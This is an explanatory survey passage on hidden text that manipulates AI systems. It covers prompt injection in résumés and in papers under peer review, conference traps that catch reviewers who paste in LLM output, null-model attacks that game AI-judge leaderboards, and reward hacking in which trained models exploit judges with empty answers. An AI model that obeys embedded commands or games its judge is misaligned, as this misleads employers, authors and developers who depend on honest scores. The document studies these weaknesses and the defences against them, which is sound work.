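The highest figure comes from a Greenhouse survey in which 41% of US job seekers admitted to using hidden text or prompt injections (Fortune, 2025). Someone who tried it once would count even if all their other applications were clean, and some respondents may have defined "prompt injection" more loosely than the researchers did. Even so, the gap between 41% and 1% is too large to explain with any confidence.

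### A smaller share of a larger pile

In the tracking data, the share of manipulated résumés stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% from late 2019 to the end of 2023, jumped to about 1.2% in 2024, and fell back to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. In the matching data, it fell from around 1.5% in mid-2024 to about 1.0% in late 2025. The abstract's statement that prevalence has "increased noticeably over the past one to two years" fits the 2024 jump but not the later decline.

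The estimated number of manipulated résumés in the matching product still rose, because hireEZ was receiving many more résumés. This rise is probably the source of the most dramatic figure about the practice, which appears in *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* (Kingery, 2026), a Duke University news release about the study: "the numbers rose sevenfold between July 2024 and November 2025". The figure is not in the paper's text, but the matching data cover exactly those months. If the number rose sevenfold while the share fell from 1.5% to 1.0%, the total number of résumés must have grown about tenfold. The sevenfold rise would then reflect the growth of hireEZ's product, while the average applicant became less likely to hide text. The release also describes the 1% of résumés as containing hidden instructions, but fewer than one in ten of them do.

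Zhang and colleagues suspect that applicants have become more cautious as employers have learned about hidden text. As with Pearson's template detector, a fall in detections could also mean that people have found methods the detector misses.

### Why a general detector leaves the whole pile

Several companies and research groups offer detectors for prompt injection in any kind of text. To see how these would do on résumés, Zhang and colleagues put together a test set of 10,000, of which 100 were manipulated. A detector called DataSentinel caught 87 of the 100, for a recall of 87%, which sounds useful. But its precision was 0.9%, and the number of résumés it flagged follows from the two figures:

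$$\text{flagged}=\frac{\text{recall}\times\text{manipulated}}{\text{precision}}=\frac{0.87\times 100}{0.009}\approx 9{,}700$$

A recruiter who used DataSentinel to decide which résumés to check by hand would have to check nearly all of them. Picking résumés at random would work slightly better, since a random 9,700 would include about 97 manipulated ones, ten more than DataSentinel caught.

Two other general detectors failed in the opposite way. PromptArmor flagged about 12 résumés, 7 of them correctly, and PromptGuard flagged about 11, 5 of them correctly, so each missed at least 93 of the 100 manipulated résumés. Both look for wording that resembles a command, but most of the manipulated résumés contained only skills and experience. HCD, which looks for invisible text, flagged about 128 of every 10,000 résumés in the earlier comparison, few enough for a person to read, and roughly 110 of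 those flags were right.

Rarity is a problem even for a very good detector, as it was for the hypothetical teacher looking for altered answers. Augey and colleagues trained a detector to find commands in résumés and had a larger language model check its flags. On 1,945 real résumés, 168 of which contained commands, the best version caught 165 and raised 3 false alarms. However, the sample had been deliberately enriched with résumés that contained commands. If one résumé in 10,000 contains a command, which is Indeed's minimum estimate, and the detector performs equally well, it would catch 98 of the 100 commands in a million résumés and raise about 1,700 false alarms. Only about one flag in 18 would be correct. That figure is uncertain, because three false alarms are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely and commands may be more common than Indeed's minimum.

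### Whether hidden text changes who gets hired

The hireEZ study cannot show what effect hidden text has on hiring, because its data did not include hiring decisions and the researchers chose not to test attacks on live systems, which might have harmed real applicants. The evidence on effects comes from experiments with hidden commands and praise, which are the rare kind of hidden text.

In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) had two models rank ten invented applicants for an IT support job. When all ten had the same experience, adding one sentence of praise moved an applicant up by an average of 4.2 places with DeepSeek-V3.2 but only 0.6 with GPT-4o mini. An order to rank the applicant above everyone else moved the applicant up 4.1 places with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 2.4 with GPT-4o mini.

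These gains shrank as more applicants did the same, and with DeepSeek they nearly vanished once about eight in ten had added the text. Simple arithmetic explains why. If $k$ of $N$ equal applicants use the trick and take the top $k$ places, their average rank improves from $(N+1)/2$ to $(k+1)/2$, so the average gain cannot exceed

$$\frac{N+1}{2}-\frac{k+1}{2}=\frac{N-k}{2}$$

In a pool of ten applicants, a lone manipulator can gain at most 4.5 places on average. The limit falls to 2.5 places when five applicants hide text and to zero when all ten do. DeepSeek's result was therefore close to the worst possible. If the real rate is about 1%, an applicant who hides text in a pool of ten will usually be the only one doing so, which is when the trick works best.

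In another test, five applicants had ten years of experience and the other five had five years. Baxi and colleagues write that manipulation "occasionally" let a weaker applicant outrank a stronger one. That word seems too mild for DeepSeek's results. The instruction to rank the applicant first raised less experienced applicants by an average of 6.5 places. Their average starting rank could have been no worse than 8 (places 6 to 10), so the manipulated résumé must have ended up at 1.5 or better on average.

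The choice of model and prompt matters a great deal here too. Akdemir and Levy tested ten commands and emotional appeals on five OpenAI models, with 24 combinations of prompt and output format. The models judged whether a résumé met each of an employer's criteria, and an attack succeeded if it significantly reduced how often the model found no evidence at all that a criterion was met. The success rate ranged from 0.8% for o4-mini to 52.1% for GPT-4.1 mini. The best prompt wrapped the résumé in tags and included a warning, both before and after it, that this particular candidate was trying to manipulate the model. This reduced the rate to zero for every model except the smallest, GPT-4.1 nano. The researchers had expected the warning to cause problems with honest résumés, but the only side effect was that o4-mini sometimes refused to answer.

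All these models are old by now, and newer ones probably resist commands better, as they do in grading. But even a model that ignores every command in a résumé will still count a hidden skill or certificate, because its job is to read qualifications.

The evidence on hidden keywords consists of little more than brief reports and opinion. Dartmouth mentions controlled tests in which added keywords raised an applicant's rank, sometimes by ten places or more. In Fortune (2024), Tomas Chamorro-Premuzic of ManpowerGroup says white text works but might account for 10% or 15% of the difference between an accepted résumé and a rejected one. Recruiters quoted by Built In say it does not influence the software or the people who use it, but they have a reason to discourage the practice, so their word alone does not settle whether it works.

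### Sending the model only what is on the page

An employer can avoid having to detect hidden commands by removing invisible text from every résumé before the model reads it. In *ResumeShield*, Barach (2026) tested this and other defences on 104 synthetic documents, 72 of which contained a command. An attack counted as a success only if the program obeyed the command, raised the score by more than 10 points out of 100 or moved the applicant into the top category. This is a stricter standard than counting any rise in score.

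| Defence | Attacks that still succeeded, out of 72 |
|---|---|
| None | 72 (100%) |
| Delete phrases that look like commands | 44 (61.1%) |
| Remove text that does not appear on the page | 24 (33.3%) |
| Both of these, and clean up disguised characters | 12 (16.7%) |
| Mark the résumé as data, with no filtering | 0 (0%) |

The zero in the last row does not show how well marking the résumé as data would protect a language model, because the test did not use one. Marking the résumé as data means putting it between two markers and telling the model not to follow any commands inside them. Barach's screener was a simple program written to follow commands outside the markers and ignore those inside, so the result was bound to be zero. Barach acknowledges that the markers would work only partially on a real model. In Akdemir and Levy's tests on real models, tags without a warning made little difference,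 reducing the success rate from 54% to 48% in one setup and from 34% to 30% in another.

The 33.3% for removing invisible text is more informative. The test used nine techniques on eight documents each. Six techniques, including white text, zero-size text and hidden comments, hide the command from a reader, and removing invisible text should stop all 48 of those attacks. The 24 that remain match the other three techniques, in which the command is visible on the page. Two of these disguise the command from a filter with look-alike letters or invisible characters between the visible ones, but a recruiter could still read it. Removing invisible text therefore seems to work as intended, leaving the model and the recruiter with the same résumé.

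Barach calls the attacker's position a concealment dilemma because a detector that looks for hidden text can find a hidden command, while a recruiter who reads the page can see a visible one. ResumeShield's detector missed only 4 of the 72 attacks, all of them reworded commands in plain view.

Barach concludes that marking the résumé as data matters more than filtering. For the résumés in the hireEZ study, filtering probably matters more, because over 90% of the manipulated ones contained hidden qualifications and no command. A model that treats those qualifications strictly as data will still give credit for them, but removing invisible text removes them. ResumeShield does not yet handle PDFs, which are harder because text can also sit behind an image or outside the page. Stripping the formatting, one of the countermeasures Dartmouth lists, is not enough by itself. It lets a person see the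 hidden text, as Taylor did, but the text still reaches the model.

### The applicant's side of the bargain

Hiding text takes a few minutes and no special skill. Kingery mentions instructional videos and free templates, and some applicants may not know that a template they downloaded contains hidden text. Akdemir and Levy suggest that a third-party tool could also have added the text without permission, so they would rather make the attack fail than punish the applicant. Barach recommends sending flagged résumés to a person instead of rejecting them automatically.

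An applicant who knowingly hides text in a résumé gets almost no feedback. The Edgenuity pupils saw their marks within a second, but a rejected applicant rarely learns whether the hidden text did nothing, got them caught or never reached a model. However, the applicant can send the same file to a hundred employers at no extra cost, and it needs to work on only one. The main risk, as with commands in exam answers, is that the evidence stays in the file. An employer could search a million old applications with HCD for about $100, at $0.0001 per résumé.

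An applicant who hides text in a résumé usually stands to gain a place among the résumés that a recruiter reads. At hireEZ, people make all the final screening decisions, and a recruiter who opens the file will see a page without the hidden skills. An applicant whose visible résumé is weak will probably go no further, but one who was just below the cut-off may get an interview in place of somebody whose résumé no person opened and who doesn't know there is anything to complain about.

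## Hidden instructions in papers under peer review

Some researchers have used white or tiny text to hide instructions in the PDFs of their papers, as job applicants have done with résumés. Employers choose to screen résumés by machine, but in peer review a conference or journal asks a few researchers in the field to read each submitted paper and write reports, often with scores. An editor or committee then decides whether to publish it. A hidden instruction can affect this process only if a reviewer gives the paper to a language model, which many conferences and journals forbid.

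### The July 2025 discoveries

Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* (2025) reported hidden instructions in 17 papers on arXiv, a website where researchers post manuscripts before formal review. The lead authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries, including Waseda University in Japan, KAIST in South Korea and Columbia University in the US. Most of the papers were in computer science.

A few days later, Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, searched for typical phrases and found 18 papers. Ten contained instructions to give a positive review, three to recommend acceptance, and two to do both. The other three contained an outline for the review, with major strengths to praise and trivial weaknesses to mention. The same searches on four other preprint sites found nothing. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret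 Messages in Their Papers*, *Nature* also found 18 papers, with authors from 44 institutions in 11 countries. *Nature*'s institution count is higher than Nikkei's, probably because *Nature* included all authors and Nikkei only lead authors.

Many of the instructions had identical wording, so authors had presumably copied them from one another. In *Hey, Neurips and ICML*, the statistician Andrew Gelman traced the idea to a November 2024 social media post whose author wanted to expose the weakness rather than exploit it.

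These counts are minimums. The Blog of the APA's *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (2025) explains that arXiv encourages authors to upload their source files, lets anyone download them and keeps every old version. The searches therefore found authors who forgot to delete the text before posting. Anyone who hid it only in the copy sent to a conference would not be counted.

A KAIST associate professor told Nikkei Asia that the hidden text was inappropriate and that the team would withdraw its paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). In a public apology, *Official Statements on the Recent Incidents Involving My Preprints*, a KAIST doctoral student named Lee takes sole responsibility for another such paper and says that the co-authors knew nothing about the text. The National University of Singapore said that a paper by its researchers was no longer under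 review and that the online versions were now correct. But The Star's *‘Give a positive review’* (2025) reports that an older version on arXiv still contained the instruction on 10 July.

ICML's *Publication Ethics* says that the organisers found hidden instructions in "a handful" of the papers accepted for 2025. They had learned of the practice only after deciding which papers to accept, and the conference was about a week away, so they let the acceptances stand and reported the authors to the conference's board. Nobody knows whether the hidden text helped the papers get accepted.

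### An attack that needs a careless reviewer

The attacker relies on a reviewer to upload the PDF to a chatbot and submit the chatbot's review more or less unread.

Although people officially examine every paper, a reviewer who should catch hidden instructions may let them through by giving the paper to a chatbot. When a Dutch news agency gave ChatGPT one of the 2025 papers, the chatbot at first flagged the hidden text as an integrity violation, according to Cursor's *Hidden AI prompt in academic papers proves effective*. A reviewer who got such a warning might keep quiet, because reporting it would probably mean admitting to having uploaded the paper.

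The attacker's chances depend on how many reviewers do this. If each of $n$ reviewers independently gives the paper to a model with probability $p$, the chance that at least one does is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With four reviewers and a $p$ of 10%, the chance that the instruction affects at least one review is about 34%. If it affects one review and raises that score from 5 to 8, the average rises by only 0.75 points, and whoever makes the decision still has three unaffected reviews.

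Estimates of $p$ are poor. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) cites a *Nature* survey in which more than half of researchers said they used AI tools during peer review, but that figure could include people who only polish their English.

### Was it a trap?

A Waseda professor who co-authored one of the papers told Nikkei Asia that the hidden text was "a counter against 'lazy reviewers' who use AI". An anonymous author interviewed by the Blog of the APA compared hiding such text to putting hot sauce in your lunch to catch a colleague who steals it, since "nothing happens if no one breaks the rules". This author had a real grievance, because their paper had been rejected after what looked like an AI-written review and the editors had not assigned another reviewer.

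ICML compares hidden instructions to bribes, arguing that an author who offers a bribe is guilty of misconduct even though the reviewer isn't supposed to take it. Lin points out that a real trap for reviewers who use AI would contain a neutral or absurd instruction, such as to review a completely different paper, but the instructions in the 18 papers all favoured the author.

Lin's objection seems decisive. A glowing review written on command looks like any other glowing review, so the supposed trap catches nobody, and the author gets a better score at the expense of competing papers. When the APA blog's interviewer suggested a neutral instruction, the author agreed it would have been wiser but worried that the reviewer would notice the odd result and work around it. Having the model include an inconspicuous phrase that the organisers can search for later would solve that problem.

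### Experiments on AI-written reviews

Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, had ten models review 1,000 papers submitted to ICLR 2024, another large machine-learning conference. Each model reviewed the papers with no injected note, with a short note praising the paper and asking for high scores, and with a note asking for low scores. GPT-5 mini rated 54% of the papers favourably with no note, 100% with the positive note and 0% with the negative one.

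Most of the other models already rated papers so favourably that a positive note could hardly raise their ratings. Without one, Gemini 2.5 Pro rated 94% of the papers favourably and Mistral Medium 99%, while 43% of the human reviewers' ratings were favourable. Three models' ratings hardly changed with either note, but more than half of their ratings were numbers not on the conference's scale, so a reviewer could not simply have copied them into the form.

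Keuper added the notes after converting the PDFs to text, so they always reached the model. In a separate test, ChatGPT could read white and tiny text in an uploaded PDF, but Gemini's website could not, so a hidden instruction would have had no effect there.

Li and colleagues tested 12 models on 898 papers from two large machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS (2022) and ICLR (2023 and 2025). They used a special font that displays a harmless line, such as a copyright notice, while the underlying characters spell out a command to write a positive review. Among papers that a model had originally scored below 8 out of 10, they counted how many rose to 8 ("accept" on ICLR's scale) or higher.

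If a model already gives high scores without the command, there are few low-scoring papers for the command to raise. The last column of the table therefore multiplies the previous two columns to give the share of all papers that the command raised to a score of 8 or more.

| Model and conference | Below 8 without the command | Share of those lifted to 8 or more | Share of all papers lifted |
|---|---|---|---|
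| Gemini 3 Flash, NeurIPS 2022 | 44.3% | 65.4% | 29.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, ICLR 2025 | 13.3% | 62.6% | 8.3% |
| GPT-4o mini, NeurIPS 2022 | 28.0% | 94.1% | 26.3% |
| GPT-4o mini, ICLR 2025 | 59.7% | 25.8% | 15.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, ICLR 2025 | 80.5% | 3.8% | 3.1% |
| GPT-5.4, ICLR 2025 | 96.0% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

On the ICLR 2025 papers, Gemini 3 Flash obeyed the command much more often than GPT-4o mini, but authors had less to gain from manipulating it because it already gave most papers at least an 8. The sample somewhat exaggerates how little they had to gain, since the conference had accepted about three quarters of the ICLR 2025 papers in it. The study's text reports a 70.9% success rate for Gemini 3 Flash, but its results table gives 63% to 69% across the three conferences, so the table's range is the safer figure.

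The command's position also mattered. On Gemini 3 Flash, it worked best at the end of the paper, where it raised the scores of 87% of low-scoring papers to 8 or more. But in the Wharton gradings, a command at the end of a research paper had no effect on Gemini 3 Pro.

Lin found that hidden instructions made no difference when the reviewer explicitly asked for criticism. *Publish to Perish* (2025) tested an instruction from one of the real papers on GPT-4o, which ignored the part about leaving out weaknesses and would have written a positive review even without the instruction.

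None of these experiments tested acceptance decisions. They measured one model's score, without the other reviewers, the authors' replies or the committee's discussion.

### Hidden text from the organisers

The best evidence from a live conference comes from ICML's organisers, who hid text in every paper submitted in 2026. Reviewers worked under one of two policies, described by Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*. Policy A banned language models completely, while Policy B let reviewers use them to understand the paper and polish the review. No reviewer who strongly preferred Policy B was assigned to Policy A.

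For each paper, the organisers picked two phrases at random from a list of 170,000 and hid an instruction to include both in the review. There are about 14 billion possible pairs, so a reviewer was very unlikely to include both phrases by accident. The organisers estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance of even one false accusation among all the Policy A reviews, and a person checked every match.

The organisers caught 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use a language model. They deleted these reviews and removed 51 reviewers who had broken the rule in more than half of their reviews. ICML requires a nominated reviewer for each paper in return for reviewing it, and 398 of the 506 were nominees. The organisers rejected the 497 papers they were nominated for, about 2% of all submissions, which also affected their co-authors.

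The true number of violations was probably much higher. News of the hidden text was public for almost the whole review period, and reviewers could avoid detection by rewording the chatbot's output. Models also didn't always follow the instruction in tests shortly before the submission deadline, though most did over 80% of the time.

Hidden text reached a model and changed a submitted review at least 795 times. An author's hidden request for praise could reach a model the same way, although the model might be less likely to follow it. Unlike adding two phrases, praising a weak paper conflicts with the reviewer's request for an honest assessment.

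The 1% also gives a rough lower limit for $p$. At that rate, about 4% of papers with four reviewers would have at least one review pasted from a chatbot. The rate among Policy A reviewers alone must have been higher, because the 1% is a share of all reviews.

NeurIPS did something similar in 2026, and some reviewers objected. In The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), the computer scientist Sören Auer says that presuming bad faith and setting a trap damages trust between reviewers and organisers. Auer had found hidden text after converting a PDF to Word, assumed the authors had put it there, and initially rejected the paper. He reversed his decision when he found hidden text in a second paper too, but fears that other reviewers may not have reversed theirs. The organisers said they were telling reviewers who noticed the text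 not to penalise the paper.

Sara Atito of the University of Surrey found the same instruction in all four papers she reviewed and in the conference's copy of her own paper. She called it a poor method that doesn't solve the larger problems of peer review. Nihar Shah, who led the ICML effort, reported "overwhelming support" from researchers tired of pasted reviews.

Auer's mistake is serious because it can hurt an author who did nothing wrong. A human reviewer might also easily write the example phrases in The Transmitter, such as "The claims of the paper". Unless NeurIPS combines several phrases or varies them between papers, a match would be weaker evidence than a match with one of ICML's random pairs. The organisers declined to give details, saying that doing so would make the method less effective.

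### What the author risks

The penalties for authors have become severe. ICLR's 2026 policy treats a hidden request for a positive review as attempted collusion, and if a reviewer submits the resulting review, both the author and the reviewer are responsible. Under ICML's *Peer-review Ethics*, prompt injection can lead to the rejection of every paper by the same author, even if some co-authors didn't know about it. ICML also collects offenders' names and may share them with other conferences and journals. NeurIPS (2026) also strictly prohibits the practice. Even before such rules were common, a conference with no explicit ban rejected a paper by the author who spoke to the Blog of the APA, citing "scientific misconduct".

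Even when review is anonymous, the organisers know who wrote each paper and can search every submission for phrases common in hidden instructions. If the hidden text is also in the arXiv version, the evidence is public and permanent, and anyone can reveal white text by selecting it with a mouse. Future employers could then find it in a paper with all the co-authors' names on it, whereas a job applicant's hidden text stays in an employer's private files.

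The attack could become more attractive as conferences officially adopt AI reviewing, because it would no longer depend on a reviewer breaking the rules. Lin reports that AAAI, a general AI conference, began giving every paper an AI-written review for its 2026 meeting, in addition to the human reviews and without a score. But with an official system, the organisers can also remove invisible text before the model receives the paper, which they cannot do when a reviewer uses a private chatbot.

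Having a language model rewrite a paper is a safer way to get better AI reviews than hiding instructions in it. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) found that one such rewrite, with no hidden text, was enough to raise a paper's scores from AI reviewers and broke no conference's rules. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) cites another experiment in which rewriting raised scores by an average of 0.45 points without changing the science. NeurIPS calls such tuning a "gray zone" and warns reviewers allowed to use its approved model that authors may have tailored their papers to AI reviewers.

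## Empty answers that AI judges score highly

AI developers use language models to grade the output of other language models. The grading model, called a judge, receives a question and an answer, sometimes with a reference answer or a rival answer, and returns a score or a verdict. Judges can grade thousands of answers in the time a person needs for a few, so often nobody reads the answers.

One use of AI judges is ranking models on public leaderboards. On AlpacaEval 2.0, each model answers the same 805 questions. For each question, the judge compares the model's answer with one from a fixed reference model and picks the better one. A model's win rate is the share of these comparisons it wins. Anyone can submit a model, according to AlpacaEval's *Leaderboard*.

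The other use is training. In reinforcement learning, a model answers a question several times, something scores the answers, and the training program adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. In mathematics, an ordinary program can score answers by comparing the final result with the correct one. But Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found in *From Accuracy to Robustness* that such programs rejected an average of 14% of correct answers, usually because the format was unexpected. A language model handles different formats better, and it can also score answers to questions that have no single correct result.

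In both settings, judges have given high scores to answers with no content at all, emptier even than the gibberish that e-rater scored highly.

### A constant answer at the top of the leaderboard

In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) built "null models", programs that ignore the question and always return the same text. They first tried persuasive texts, such as claims that the answer met every criterion. The judge, a 2023 version of GPT-4, gave these a win rate below 1%.

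A text that imitated the layout of the judge's prompt did much better. It made the real comparison appear to be over, then supplied a fake one with a trivial question and two blank answers. The researchers arranged the labels so that the null model tended to win whether its answer came first or second. The text exploits the same weakness as a student's command to a grader.

They then used random search to improve the text. A program made small changes to a string of meaningless characters at the start of the text and kept the changes that made the judge more likely to choose the null model.

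| Leaderboard | Null model, handwritten text | Null model, after random search | Best verified real model, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (win rate, adjusted for length) | 76.8% | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto (win rate) | 67.2% | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench (score from 1 to 10) | 7.75 | 9.55 | 8.96 |

AlpacaEval adjusts for length to stop models from winning with long-winded answers. The null model's handwritten answer was short, so the adjustment raised its win rate from 59.5% to 76.8%.

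The attack needed fairly little access. The researchers could query the judge and knew the layout of its prompt, but they didn't use its internal parameters or the leaderboard's questions. For AlpacaEval, they ran the search on ten questions from a public collection.

They also tried two defences. The first was a filter that measures how unlikely a text is according to a small language model. They set its limit at the highest value among GPT-4's genuine answers so that it would block none of them, but the handwritten text also passed. The second was to keep the judge's real prompt secret and publish only paraphrases of it. With the open model Llama 3 8B as the judge, a text developed on the paraphrases still achieved a 92.1% adjusted win rate on the real prompt.

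A company launching a model would have the most to gain from a high score. Buntz (2026) points out in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* that companies quote such scores in press releases and investors use them to justify valuations. But that publicity also makes a null model a poor way to cheat, because people would try the new leader and find that it cannot answer a question. If the leaderboard published a single sample answer, the first person to open it would see a jumble of brackets and a fake question. A second sample would be identical, so even a program that only counts duplicates would expose the trick.

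Zheng and colleagues warn that a determined cheat could use a language model to write subtler texts, but they did not test this. They did test adding their own text to real GPT-3.5 answers, and the combined answers also had win rates above 90% with open judges. The first lines of each answer would look normal, but anyone who read to the end would see the added block. A company would take less risk by tuning its model to the length and style that judges prefer, since those answers contain nothing a reader would call cheating.

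The judge that gave these scores and the models it ranked are long out of date, but newer benchmarks have had similar problems. Buntz reports that a program from a team at Berkeley scored 100% on six of eight benchmarks for AI agents (models that carry out tasks) without completing any tasks. According to slides titled *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, an agent could pass parts of another benchmark, τ-bench, by doing nothing. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) presents BenchJack, a tool that searches for such exploits automatically so that benchmark makers can fix them.

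### A training run that ended in two words

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found the problem by accident while training a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with a larger one, Qwen2.5-72B, as the judge. During training, the average answer shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or fragments of words). The researchers then gave the trained model 5,000 new questions. It answered 94% of them with the same two-word phrase, which introduced a thought process, with nothing after it. The judge marked about 90% of the model's answers correct.

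The researchers then tested ten empty answers on a range of judges. Some were a blank space or a punctuation mark. Others were openers, such as the word "solution" in one of four languages, with no solution after it. The judge always had the correct answer for comparison. The table shows the false-positive rate across five sets of questions, meaning the share of questions on which the judge accepted an empty answer.

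| Judge | Average | Worst combination of answer and question set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Master-RM-7B, the retrained judge | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Larger judges were not safer. Qwen2.5-72B accepted empty answers about five times as often as Qwen2.5-7B. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a large model tends to solve the question itself and then compare the reference answer with its own solution instead of the submitted answer. When they removed the question from the prompt, Qwen2.5-72B's average rate of accepting empty answers fell from 87.6% to zero on a set of school arithmetic problems, which supports this explanation. On a set of general reasoning questions, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, and judges often need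 to see such questions to grade the answers.

Asking the judge to reason step by step and taking a majority vote of five verdicts was unreliable. On one set of general questions, it reduced Qwen2.5-72B's rate from 51.4% to 5.3%, but on the arithmetic problems, it raised Qwen2.5-7B's rate from 12.8% to 87.6%.

To train a judge that rejects empty answers, the researchers had GPT-4o mini write 20,000 solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, and labelled these fragments as wrong. They added them to 160,000 ordinary grading examples and trained Qwen2.5-7B on the whole set. The new judge rejected nearly all the empty answers, although none of the ten was in its training data, and it agreed with human graders as well as GPT-4o did. The test covered only ten fixed answers, though, and a model in training may produce other kinds.

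### Why training needs no attacker

In Zhao and colleagues' training run, nobody was trying to fool the judge, so the two-word answers were anomalous but not adversarial. The run could generate up to 120,000 answers, and training made the rewarded ones more likely, whatever they contained.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as the sum of the answer's true quality, the judge's biases and random noise. It defines reward hacking as what happens when training increasingly raises the bias part of the score instead of the quality part. Noise largely cancels out because it favours different answers each time, whereas a bias keeps favouring the same kind of answer.

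A small example shows how fast this can happen. Suppose a model gives an empty answer once in 1,000 attempts, and the judge always accepts it. The other answers are honest attempts, half of them correct, and the judge grades these perfectly. Suppose also that each round of training makes each kind of answer more common in proportion to how often it earns a reward. If $p_t$ is the share of empty answers after $t$ rounds, $a$ the rate at which the judge accepts them and $h$ the rate at which it accepts honest attempts, then

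$$\frac{p_{t+1}}{1-p_{t+1}}=\frac{a}{h}\cdot\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}$$

Here $a=1$ and $h=0.5$, so the ratio of empty to honest answers doubles every round.

| Rounds | Empty answers | Answers the judge accepts | Answers that are correct | Chance that 50 random answers include an empty one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 50% | 50% | 5% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 52% | 48% | 79% |
| 10 | 51% | 75% | 25% | almost 100% |
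| 15 | 97% | 99% | 1.5% | almost 100% |

A developer who looked only at the judge's scores would see a model getting steadily better.

Empty answers spread faster when the questions are harder. If only one honest attempt in five is correct, empty answers make up three quarters of all answers after five rounds. If nine in ten are correct, empty answers take about 66 rounds to reach half. If the judge accepts honest attempts more often than empty answers, the empty answers disappear. Real training is more complicated, partly because the honest attempts also improve.

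A model trained on an AI judge's scores can find a trick through random variation in its answers, whereas a cheating student has to think of one. The search needs no computing beyond the training run itself, and the threat of punishment can't deter it as it might deter a student. The developer is harmed, having paid for a useless model.

Huang and colleagues trained a model on mathematics using a judge they had fine-tuned for accuracy. After about 450 training steps, rewards rose suddenly because the model had begun to answer with a single curly bracket or a long stretch of gibberish. In a comparable run, the model did not learn to exploit the original, less accurate judge. In *Gaia2* (2026), an agent in training learned to put strings of increasingly complex code in its actions, which led the judge to accept failed attempts. Adding a style check solved the problem.

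### Predicting which weakness training finds

A judge may accept many kinds of empty answer, but training can only reinforce those the model actually produces. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combined the two conditions in a measure they call exposure:

$$\text{exposure}=N\times\hat p\times\text{FPR}$$

$N$ is the number of answers per training step, $\hat p$ is the share that follow a given empty pattern, and FPR is the judge's false-positive rate for that pattern. With 256 answers per step, a pattern that makes up 1% of answers and that the judge wrongly accepts 80% of the time produces about two undeserved rewards per step.

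In the main experiments, training exploited a weakness in 12 runs. The first pattern to spread had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest false-positive rate in only six. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 spread. Training exploited weaknesses only on hard questions, as the small example would suggest.

These results also show that models do not always discover empty answers by accident. The model was small, and only 19 of its 174,760 initial answers matched any of the 14 empty patterns in the study. Even if the judge had accepted every such answer, the model would have received about one undeserved reward every 36 steps. The researchers therefore had to plant empty answers in the model's earlier training data, and in runs without planted answers no pattern spread within 300 steps. Zhao's and Huang's experiments used a larger model and no planted answers.

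Blocking one pattern may not help for long. In two runs, Lyu and colleagues repeated the training with a rule that rejected the first pattern to spread. A different pattern took over only 10 or 20 steps later than the original had.

The study also tested two judges released in 2026. Qwen3.6-35B accepted a lone curly bracket as the answer to 84.7% of 471 mathematics problems but accepted hardly any other empty answers. Qwen3.8-27B accepted each of the 14 patterns on at most 1.5% of the problems. This is a large improvement, although the Qwen3.6 result shows that a judge can reject nearly every kind of empty answer and still have one serious weakness. The study did not test the leading closed models.

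High accuracy on ordinary answers doesn't show that a judge will reject empty ones. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), GPT-5.5 judged 98% to 100% of answers correctly, depending on the prompt. But a set of ordinary answers rarely includes one that is just a bracket, and Huang and colleagues' more accurate judge was easier to exploit.

### What reading a sample would catch

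If a share $p$ of a model's outputs contains an exploit, and a reader has a notice rate $v$, the chance of catching at least one in a random sample of $n$ is

$$1-(1-pv)^n$$

For a bracket or a two-word answer, $v$ is close to 1. In the small example, someone reading 50 answers would probably miss the problem at the start but would very likely find it by round five, when the model has lost little of its ability. The reader therefore has to sample throughout the run. Simple programs that count duplicates or track answer length would also have flagged Zhao's collapsed model.

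Reading works much less well when the exploit looks like ordinary work. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to answer medical and science questions. The judge had a checklist for each question and credited every item it judged satisfied. Three stronger models then checked those credits.

With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the model learned to get credit it had not earned. At the first check on the medical questions, all three stronger models rejected 39% of the newly credited items, and that share later rose to 65%. The answers had content, but some satisfied only half of a two-part item, some left the required point unstated, and others covered the right topic without making the specific claim. A doctor with the checklist might find these errors, but someone skimming for nonsense would miss them.

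Suppose half the outputs contain an error of this kind and a reader notices one in 50 of those errors. The reader would have only about a 40% chance of noticing any in a sample of 50 outputs. Even then, the reader might not be alarmed, because every judge makes some mistakes. The reader would need to know whether the mistakes were becoming more common.

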